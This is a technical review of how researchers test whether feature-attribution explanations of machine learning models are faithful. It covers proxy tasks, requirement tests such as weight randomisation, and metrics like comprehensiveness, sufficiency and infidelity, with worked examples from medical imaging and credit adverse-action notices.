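# Testing whether explanations of machine learning models are faithful: requirement tests, proxy tasks and the missing proofs

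## What a faithful explanation is and why it has to be tested

A machine learning model learns its rule from examples, and in most modern systems nobody can read that rule from the millions of numbers that encode it. Explanation methods try to show, in terms a person can follow, why a model gave a particular output. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model used to reach that output. No general proof of faithfulness exists, so researchers have to test for it.

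*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that learns to detect cancer from X-ray images. Some of the images come from a general hospital and the rest from a specialised cancer centre, where far more patients have cancer and every image has a small timestamp in the top-left corner. A network can score well on such data by using the timestamp instead of the tissue, but it will then fail at any hospital that prints no timestamp.

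Developers who suspected the timestamp could test it by running each image with and without it and comparing the outputs. But they cannot list every such artefact in advance, so they use a heat map, which colours each pixel by its supposed importance to the output, and a person checks it for anything odd. This works only if the heat map shows what the network uses. If the network relies on the timestamp but the map highlights the lung, a radiologist will approve a broken model.

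Real hospital data can have the same structure. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

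Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from the original two hospitals. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Someone who cropped out the token because the heat map highlighted it would therefore not have removed the shortcut.

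When a model performs worse at a new hospital, it may be relying on a shortcut, but the drop doesn't show which one. Models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on synthetic chest X-rays, acknowledges that heat maps have helped researchers find visible shortcuts in medical models. It also warns that experts must go through large sets of maps by hand, and that some maps stay nearly the same after a tester scrambles the network's weights.

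### Models, features and attributions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) represents a model as a function f that takes an input x of d numbers and returns a single number f(x). For a classifier, this number is usually the score for one class, such as "cancer". Each entry of the input is a feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. An attribution gives every feature a score meant to show its importance to f(x). For an image, these scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map. Many methods also need a baseline, an input x′ that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image or the average of the training data.

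A few attribution methods recur in this literature. The gradient method takes the slope of the score with respect to each feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the score changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount. Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the feature's value. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies each feature's average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Its attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

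Guided Backpropagation also sends a gradient back through the network, but it drops negative signals at each ReLU (a unit that passes positive values and blocks negative ones). This tends to give cleaner pictures. GradCAM takes the coarse grids of activity in a late layer of an image network, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, adds the grids together and keeps the positive part.

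LIME makes many copies of the input with parts switched off, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Its coefficients are the attributions. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average contribution to the score over all possible orders of adding the features. In practice, SHAP usually estimates this average from samples. Attention weights come from inside the model. Many language models combine word representations in a weighted sum, and some researchers read these weights as a measure of each word's importance.

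These methods can give different results for the same model even when every calculation is correct. For example, a model with one feature x might output x up to x = 1 and 1 for all larger values. At x = 2, a small change in x doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1, because the output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

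An attribution is a mathematical property of the model's function. Calling that property "importance" is a further step, and Zhou and colleagues argue that this is the step that needs justification.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on natural language processing, separates faithfulness from plausibility. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, regardless of what the model did. An explanation can have either quality without the other. A heat map that highlights the timestamp on a cancer scan looks absurd to a radiologist, but it is faithful if the model relied on the timestamp. A map that highlights a shadow in the lung looks sensible even if the shadow had no effect on the output.

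A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do more harm than no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) survey more than 110 explanation methods in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*. They cite experiments on reoffending, college admission and credit in which a model relied on sensitive features such as race or gender, and an unfaithful explanation could hide this.

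Researchers often confuse the two properties when they argue for a new method. SmoothGrad, a variant of the gradient method, became popular because its maps were less noisy and easier to read. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has shown that a correct map should be smooth. If the network responds to scattered pixels, a faithful map will be scattered too.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, gives a stricter standard for images. A faithful map should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A map can therefore fail by leaving out the timestamp or by including tissue that the model ignored. A person can't see either mistake by looking at the map, because both depend on what happened inside the model.

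### Why human judgement cannot settle the matter

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out testing an explanation's faithfulness by asking an expert whether it makes sense. If people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not have needed it. The expert can only judge whether the model's supposed reasons resemble those the expert would have given.

Gold labels have the same weakness. Annotators mark in advance the words or image regions that justify the right answer, and the tester scores the explanation by its overlap with their marks. The marks record how people do the task, which may not be how the model does it. A text classifier may reach high accuracy from quirks of grammar that no annotator would mark, and a faithful explanation of that classifier would then get a low score. The problem is worse when the model is wrong, because the explanation should then show what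 caused the error, and there is no reason to expect this to match the evidence for the correct answer.

A third approach measures whether people make better decisions when they see the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg give a counterexample, an invented explainer for a text model that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right. Their decisions improve even though the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its output.

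Suppose a model sorts reviews into positive and negative and gets 80 out of 100 right, and an explainer highlights content words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. A user who accepts the model's answer in the first case and reverses it in the second will get all 100 right. Real explainers are never this extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between plausible explanations and correct outputs will improve users' performance to some extent. A study that measures this performance is a fair test of whether explanations are useful, but it doesn't establish whether they are faithful.

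The correlation itself is unstable. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two image networks on NIH chest X-rays and measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest, as a stand-in for how plausible it looked to a reader. They then tested how well this concentration separated correct findings from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. For one of the networks, a DenseNet, the value was 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, although the network and the heat-map method were unchanged. By this standard, an evaluator would have rejected the maps at the training hospital but seen some merit in them in Hanoi.

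This experiment compares plausibility with correctness, so it does not show that the maps were unfaithful. Chapagai and colleagues suggest how they could be faithful. When a network confidently raises a false alarm, it is responding to something in the image that it strongly associates with disease, usually inside the chest, where real disease would also be. A heat map could accurately show what the network relied on and still give no sign that the answer is wrong.

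Jacovi and Goldberg turn these arguments into guidelines. Evaluators should state whether they are measuring faithfulness or plausibility. To measure faithfulness, they should not use human ratings of the explanations, human-provided gold labels or user performance. A model advertised as "inherently interpretable" should be tested in the same way as any other. Their example is attention, which researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on it.

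The last guideline is open to some dispute. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that explanations are faithful by construction when a model is inherently interpretable, with decision logic that is explicit and small enough for a person to follow. That is reasonable for a short list of rules, where the explanation and the model are the same object. It does not carry over to attention weights, because they are only one of many components in a network.

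### Requirement tests and proxy tasks

Without human judgement, testers rely mainly on two other approaches. The first, a requirement test, checks a condition that every faithful explanation must meet. For example, an explanation of what a network has learned should change when the tester replaces the learned weights with random ones. Failing such a test is evidence against an explanation method, but passing it doesn't prove that the method is faithful.

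The heat maps of Chapagai and colleagues illustrate the second half of that rule. For both networks, the GradCAM maps changed almost completely when the researchers reset the final layer, so they passed the test. Yet on the DenseNet, LIME's concentration on the chest correlated only weakly with that of GradCAM and SHAP (0.063 to 0.454). The test had shown that the GradCAM maps depended on the trained weights, but not which of the three methods, if any, located the evidence correctly.

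A proxy task is a task that the tester creates or alters in order to know which features the trained model relies on. In the X-ray case, a tester could add a timestamp and arrange the labels so that no model can score well without using it. The timestamp is then the ground truth, the known answer against which the tester scores the explanation. A proxy task can show whether a method finds a feature that the model certainly uses, but only for that model and that kind of feature. It also avoids the objection that nobody understands the model well enough to judge its explanation, because the tester built the task and knows which feature the model needs. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers try an explanation method on a proxy task before applying it to the model they care about.

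### How researchers test in practice

Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability. Many papers therefore report a test of faithfulness without stating precisely what property they are testing.

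These percentages are approximate. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers and answered yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%, but with so small a sample the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The percentages also reflect only what papers claim to have done, so a paper that ran a poor faithfulness test counts the same as one that ran a good test.

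Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on a recent project. Most of them worked in universities. The most common check of correctness, used by 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, while 35.3% used a quantitative metric. Of the respondents, 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it, and most of this group expected their explanations to be correct because the explanations matched what they already believed. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

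Of the same respondents, 44.1% said that explanations had helped them significantly and 32.4% said moderately, though people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. Their satisfaction is evidence that explanations can be useful, but it doesn't show that the explanations were faithful, because users of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented explainer would have been satisfied too.

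## Stating exactly what the explanation claims

A statement such as "the timestamp mattered" cannot be tested until the tester decides what it means. It could mean that the network would be less confident of cancer without the timestamp, that it would give the same answer from the timestamp alone, or that deleting the timestamp would lower the score by a particular amount, such as 0.3. One of these can be true while the others are false, so the tester's first step is to pick one and write it as a formula.

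### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Let s(x) be the score that the model gives to its own answer on the input x, usually the probability of the class it predicted. When the input changes, the tester keeps measuring the score of that same class. Let R be the set of features that the explanation names. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models, defined two measures:

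comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where higher is better

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone), where lower is better

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the tester deletes the named words. A large drop suggests that the model depended on them. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only the named words, and a small drop suggests that they were enough. Confusingly, a high sufficiency value means that the words were not sufficient.

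Many methods produce a score for every word instead of a set of words. DeYoung and colleagues turn these scores into a set by taking the k highest, where k is the average number of words that human annotators marked in that dataset. The size of the set therefore depends on how much the annotators marked. If they marked twenty words on average, the tester deletes twenty, even if the model relied on two. A second version of each measure avoids the single cut-off by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the drops.

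Infidelity also tests the sizes of the attributions. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019), Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues define it for an attribution vector φ and a random change I to the input:

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where lower is better

The term φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature, then adds the results. This sum is the drop in score that the attributions predict. The term in brackets is the actual drop. An infidelity of 0 means that the attributions exactly predicted the drop for every change the tester tried.

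The infidelity formula assumes that attributions behave like slopes, so the result can be misleading if a tester enters contributions instead. Suppose s = 3x, the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. The gradient is 3, while integrated gradients gives 6, the feature's whole contribution. Deleting the feature changes it by 2 and lowers the score by 6. The gradient predicts this change correctly, 3 × 2 = 6, so its infidelity is 0. Entering the contribution of 6 unchanged gives a prediction of 12 and an infidelity of 36, although nothing is wrong with the attribution. Yeh and colleagues therefore advise comparing slopes and contributions separately.

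### One model, opposite rankings

These measures can conflict even in a model with three features. Let s = 0.8·max(x1, x2) + 0.1·x3, with the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of 0. The score is 0.9. Either x1 or x2 alone is enough to add the full 0.8 to the score, so the two are interchangeable, like a timestamp and a metal token that each reveal the hospital.

Suppose an explanation may contain only one feature. If the feature is x1, keeping only x1 gives a score of 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.1. Deleting x1 changes nothing, because x2 is still there, so comprehensiveness is 0. If the feature is x3, keeping only x3 gives 0.1, so sufficiency is 0.8. Deleting x3 lowers the score to 0.8, so comprehensiveness is 0.1. A tester who uses sufficiency will therefore choose x1, while one who uses comprehensiveness will choose x3, even though x3 supplies only a ninth of the score.

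The two measures still conflict when the explanation can name two features. The pair {x1, x2} has the better comprehensiveness (0.8, against 0.1 for {x1, x3}), but {x1, x3} has the better sufficiency (0, against 0.1 for {x1, x2}). Naming all three features gives the best possible value on both measures but gives the user no information, so the tester has to fix the number of features in advance.

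Infidelity can even give conflicting results. For example, we can compare two attribution vectors for the same model. The Shapley values are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), because x1 and x2 share the credit for the 0.8. The other vector, (0, 0, 0.1), lists how far the score drops when each feature is removed on its own.

If the tester deletes one feature at a time, the drops are 0, 0 and 0.1. The vector (0, 0, 0.1) predicts all of them, so its infidelity is 0. The Shapley values wrongly predict a drop of 0.4 for both x1 and x2, so their infidelity is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/3, or about 0.107. If the tester instead deletes x1 and x2 together, the score drops by 0.8. The Shapley values predict this drop, while (0, 0, 0.1) predicts no drop and has an infidelity of 0.64.

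If a tester mixes the two kinds of deletion, the Shapley values do better when the joint deletion makes up more than one in seven of the trials. The tester's choice of trials can therefore change which explanation does better, even though the model and the explanations stay the same.

Yeh and colleagues prove general results that explain this pattern. When the tester deletes single features, the best possible attribution records the drop from each deletion. When the tester deletes sets of features with a particular weighting by size, the best possible attribution is the Shapley value. The choice of deletions therefore largely determines which method scores best.

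Even a single comprehensiveness score can be read in two ways. DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as a check on whether the explanation selected all the features needed for the prediction. On that reading, {x1} scores 0 because it leaves out x2. *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a review of such measures by Chen, Subhash and colleagues, treats it as a check for false positives, meaning features that the explanation wrongly lists as important. On that reading, {x1} scores 0 because x1 is unimportant. Comprehensiveness detects false positives only when the number of features in the explanation is fixed, since adding an irrelevant feature to {x1, x2} would leave the score at 0.8.

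Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also conflict with real models. In the *ERASER* results for film reviews, the gradient method did better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097). The same reversal occurred in five of the seven datasets. The differences in sufficiency were small, between 0.009 and 0.015, so chance may explain some of them. The measures don't always conflict. LIME beat both methods on both measures in six of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues call how to measure faithfulness an open question.

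### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a common form for measures of this kind. Each measure has three parts. The comparisons are the changed inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment gives each comparison a value according to how well the model's response fits the explanation. The aggregation rule combines these values into one number. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

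Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ω is one comparison, ℓ is the assessment and A is the aggregation rule. Shanklin and colleagues call this formula a faithfulness functional, and they call a particular choice of ν, ℓ and A a specification.

For infidelity, the comparisons are the random changes I. The assessment is the squared gap between the predicted and actual drops, with a minus sign so that higher is better, and the aggregation rule is the average. Comprehensiveness has a single comparison, the input without the named features, and its assessment is the drop in score. In the three-feature example, the two versions of infidelity differ only in their comparisons, and this is enough to reverse the ranking.

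Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They sort the eight into three groups by what the explanation has to get right.

| Group | Claim under test | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attributions predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity; faithfulness correlation, which replaces random sets of features and correlates the drop in score with the sum of their attributions |
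| Dependence | Changing the named features changes the score | Comprehensiveness; area over the perturbation curve, which averages the drops as the tester alters features in order of rank; prediction gap on important features, which adds noise to the top-ranked features |
| Retained support and invariance | The named features support the score by themselves, or changing the other features leaves it alone | Sufficiency; insertion, which restores pixels to a blurred image in order of rank; prediction gap on unimportant features, which adds noise to the rest |

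They also construct a model with four features for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different one of three attribution vectors first. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so erratic model behaviour does not explain the disagreement.

The framework covers only tests that change the input and leave the model as it is, which excludes tests that delete features and then retrain the model. It also excludes explanations in ordinary language, because it deals only with attributions and sets of named features.

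### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because an attribution doesn't specify what it claims about the model. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features doesn't. The list {x1} could mean that the model's score depends on x1, or that x1 is enough to support the score. An attribution vector could predict how far the score will drop after each change, or only rank the features by importance. Faithfulness requires the claim to be true of the model but doesn't determine what the claim is. That depends on how people will use the explanation.

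The published measures define different quantities, so they would conflict even if each were estimated perfectly. In the three-feature example, every value is exact and the rankings still reverse, so measurement error cannot explain the reversal. Measurement error is nevertheless a real problem in practice, partly because deleting features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data.

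Alternatively, researchers may have competing concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. One might require an explanation to follow the model's internal computation, while another might care only about how the output responds to changes in the input. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight measures share one standard, because each evaluates an explanation using the model's scores on the original and changed inputs.

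This reply is weaker than the one about measurement error. The framework admits only measures that use the model through those scores, so a measure based on internal computation could not have been among the eight. Suppose that x1 and x2 are always 0 or 1, and that a program computes max(x1, x2) by reading x1 and reading x2 only if x1 is 0. At (1, 1, 1) it never reads x2. Another program could always read both features and return the same score as the first on every input. No measure in the framework can distinguish the two programs, but someone who asks which features each program used will want different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to measures for attributions and named features, and within that limit it holds up well.

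Explanation methods also differ in what they measure, as the gradient and integrated gradients do, and changing the baseline changes what a method measures. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, train a network on data in which the outcome rises by one unit for each unit of a feature X2, whose average value is 2. For a case with X2 = 2 and a perfectly fitted model, the feature's contribution would be 2 relative to a baseline of zero and 0 relative to the average, and both values would be correct.

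Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist includes what it means for a feature to be absent and what the method compares the input with. Testers need this information too, because a measure that deletes features by turning them black will penalise an attribution for being designed to compare the input with an average image instead.

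### How a setting narrows the choice: refusals of credit

When a US lender turns down a loan application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender either to state the principal reasons in an adverse action notice or to tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices as their test case because the law partly specifies what the explanation must claim.

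The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the interpretation doesn't require any one method of choosing the reasons. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on applying these duties to complex algorithms, but the Act and the interpretation are still in effect.

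These rules exclude claims that only describe borrowers. For example, a lender might know that heavy credit card use goes with a higher risk of default among people like the applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, illustrate this with an applicant whose estimated risk is 10% from the rest of the credit record and 20% once the card data are included. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. This could be true even if the lender's model gave card use little weight. Sudjianto and Burakov say that such evidence is not an adverse action reason, which has to explain the score the model produced.

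Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, do try to explain the score in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. In their procedure, a model predicts an applicant's probability p of default, and the lender refuses applicants whose p is above a threshold. The lender chooses a reference profile that it would approve under the model, then calculates the gap between the applicant's log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the reference's. It divides this gap among the factors using Shapley values, which are computed by switching the factors one by one from the reference's values to the applicant's. The factors with the largest Shapley values become the reasons in the notice.

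Nair and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers, with a threshold of 25%. One applicant has a predicted risk of 29.4%, and the reference profile has a risk of 1.6%, so the gap in log-odds is 3.24. After they group closely related variables, the age of the applicant's credit history accounts for 59.4% of the gap and recent credit inquiries for 36.2%, so the notice would give these two reasons.

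As a test of faithfulness, the procedure is a correspondence measure. Shanklin and colleagues prove that it ranks notices of a given length by a correlation. The tester replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, and the best notice is the one whose named factors tend to be in the groups whose replacement lowers the score most. This description shows that the procedure's comparisons depend on which reference the lender uses and how the procedure weighs factors that act together.

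There are good reasons to use an applicant who only just qualifies as the reference here. The notice has to explain why the model refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. One of the example methods in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Congress also wanted applicants to learn from notices where they fell short, and a comparison with someone who qualified easily shows this poorly. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a much safer profile, with a risk of 1.6% against a threshold of 25%.

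A lender that uses a reference near the threshold still has a good deal of freedom in choosing it. Sudjianto and Burakov simulate an applicant with a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) who is using 53% of the available revolving credit. When this applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who barely passed, delinquency contributes most to the gap. When the comparison is with barely passing applicants who have more similar delinquency records and use 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributes most. The model and the applicant are the same in both comparisons, but the notice would lead with a different reason.

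Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Delinquency adds 3 on its own, and inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the credit use figure in the applicant's file was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

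Ranking each factor by what happens when the tester replaces it alone does not solve the problem when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Replacing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. The three-feature model has the same structure, and x1 and x2 both score 0 under single deletion.

The law does not specify which of these rankings to use. The Wells Fargo procedure avoids counting a joint effect twice by dividing it, but changing the procedure could better help applicants find errors and improve their records. Shanklin and colleagues also leave the procedure's assessment and aggregation rule for future work. Until someone settles these questions, a lender that uses the procedure can claim that the factors it names account for the largest shares of the gap between the applicant and the chosen reference, but not that correcting those factors would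 help the applicant most.

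## Requirement tests: conditions every faithful method must meet

A requirement test can count against an explanation method but can't show that it is faithful, because an unfaithful method may also meet the condition being tested. For example, a program that ignores the network and colours pixels at random will produce a new map every time, so it will pass any test that only checks whether the map changes when the network does.

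A failure also counts against a method only for particular purposes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a tester can safely reject a method for a task if it ignores something the task depends on. If a heat map stays the same after someone replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, it can't help a developer find a fault in those weights. The map may still contain some information about the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), so it could be useful to someone studying only that.

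### Where the requirements come from

Each requirement depends on an assumption about how models work, and if that assumption is false, failing the test is only weak evidence against a method. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions behind the tests used on language models, but left open whether the assumptions are valid.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs. When the explanation is itself a model, such as a small decision tree, the assumption also justifies a direct test of fidelity, which measures how often the explanation's predictions match the original model's. For other explanations, a tester can show people the input and the explanation and ask them to guess the model's output.

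The two programs that compute max(x1, x2) are a counterexample to the model assumption, because they give identical outputs but don't always read the same features. An explanation that correctly reported which features each program read would differ between them, so the test would wrongly reject it.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method fails if it gives very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs. This test can also reject a correct explanation. For the model max(x1, x2), the inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both give an output of 1. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second, so it fails the test even though it is correct both times. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such tests are hard to run on text,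 because a tester can't change a word by a tiny amount.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heat maps rely on this assumption because they give each feature one number, which can't show that two features act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' credit example, two separate scores couldn't fully describe the joint effect of a short credit history and high credit use.

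Disproving faithfulness with these assumptions is much easier than proving it. One pair of inputs can show that a method breaks the prediction assumption, but a proof would have to cover a very large number of inputs, or all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers have relied too much on such counterexamples. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and a determined tester will always find some input where the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg would prefer to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

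### Resetting weights and shuffling labels

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests of whether a heat map depends on what the network learned. In the model parameter randomisation test, the tester makes a map for an image using the trained network, then replaces the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and makes a new map for the same image. The tester repeats this for each layer below in turn, until no learned weights are left. In another version of this test, the tester randomises one layer at a time and leaves all the others with their learned weights.

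Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, and reset it in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

In the data randomisation test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7, and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of these labels right. The network can do this only by memorising individual images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The tester then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network was trained on random diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

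Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with three kinds of measure:

- Rank correlation orders the pixels in each map by importance and compares the two orders. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. The tester can use the attributions as they are or take their absolute values first, which removes the minus signs.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps by their average values, their variation and how their values vary together. Identical maps score 1.
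- The HOG measure (histogram of oriented gradients) correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

To check that unrelated maps score near zero on these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. Every average score was within 0.002 of zero.

The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps pixel by pixel, failed. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues reset. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the one the same network gave with completely random weights.

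When Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, its Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit. A person who saw only these maps could easily have accepted them as explanations.

The failed maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image without using a model or training data. Its output can still look like an explanation of a bird classifier, because it highlights the bird's outline, which a person would expect the classifier to use.

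Adebayo and colleagues use a very small network to show how edges can appear in a heat map without any learning. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. Each pixel feeds nine ReLUs, each through a different filter weight, and the slope of the score at that pixel is the sum of the weights for the ReLUs that are switched on. In a plain area of sky, all nine are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels have the same slope. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the slope is different. This happens with random filter weights as well as learned ones. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

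### How the similarity measure changes the result

Whether integrated gradients and gradient times input pass depends on how the tester compares the maps. In the Inception v3 maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had reset several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers.

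A linear model with three features shows how this can happen. Suppose that the input is (5, 1, 0), that the trained weights are (0.3, −0.2, 0.9) and that a reset changes them to (−0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Gradient times input gives:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Random weights | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

By absolute value, the order is x1, x2, x3 both before and after the reset, so the rank correlation is 1 and the method seems to ignore the weights. With the signs kept, the order from highest to lowest is x1, x3, x2 before the reset and the exact reverse after it, so the correlation is −1.

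The absolute values have the same order in both rows because both rows include the same input. The 5 makes x1 large under almost any weights, and the 0 removes x3. The plain gradient does not include the input. Its absolute values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 before the reset and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 after it, so its order reverses even when the signs are ignored.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already raised this objection in a note about an earlier workshop paper by the same team. That paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly were defending their own method, integrated gradients, which they had introduced with Qiqi Yan the year before, but their argument can be checked with simple arithmetic.

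Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each of these pixels exactly 0, whatever the network's weights. They therefore tie for last in both rankings, which raises the correlation. If the same 80% of pixels are zero in two maps and the rest have unrelated positive values, the maps' rank correlation is about 0.98.

With the black pixels excluded, the correlation dropped sharply when Sundararajan and Taly reset the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. They traced the remaining correlation to the multiplication by the input. Two random vectors multiplied by the same digit image have an average correlation of 0.424 by the same measure. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

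Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper had failed to show that integrated gradients is untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports both signed and unsigned correlations, and its warning about judging the maps by eye still applies. A heat map that shows only absolute values hides the sign changes caused by the reset, so a viewer will see the same bird before and after. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately and agree that researchers need to design these pictures more carefully.

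SSIM has a different bias, because it rewards noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to one factor in its formula:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

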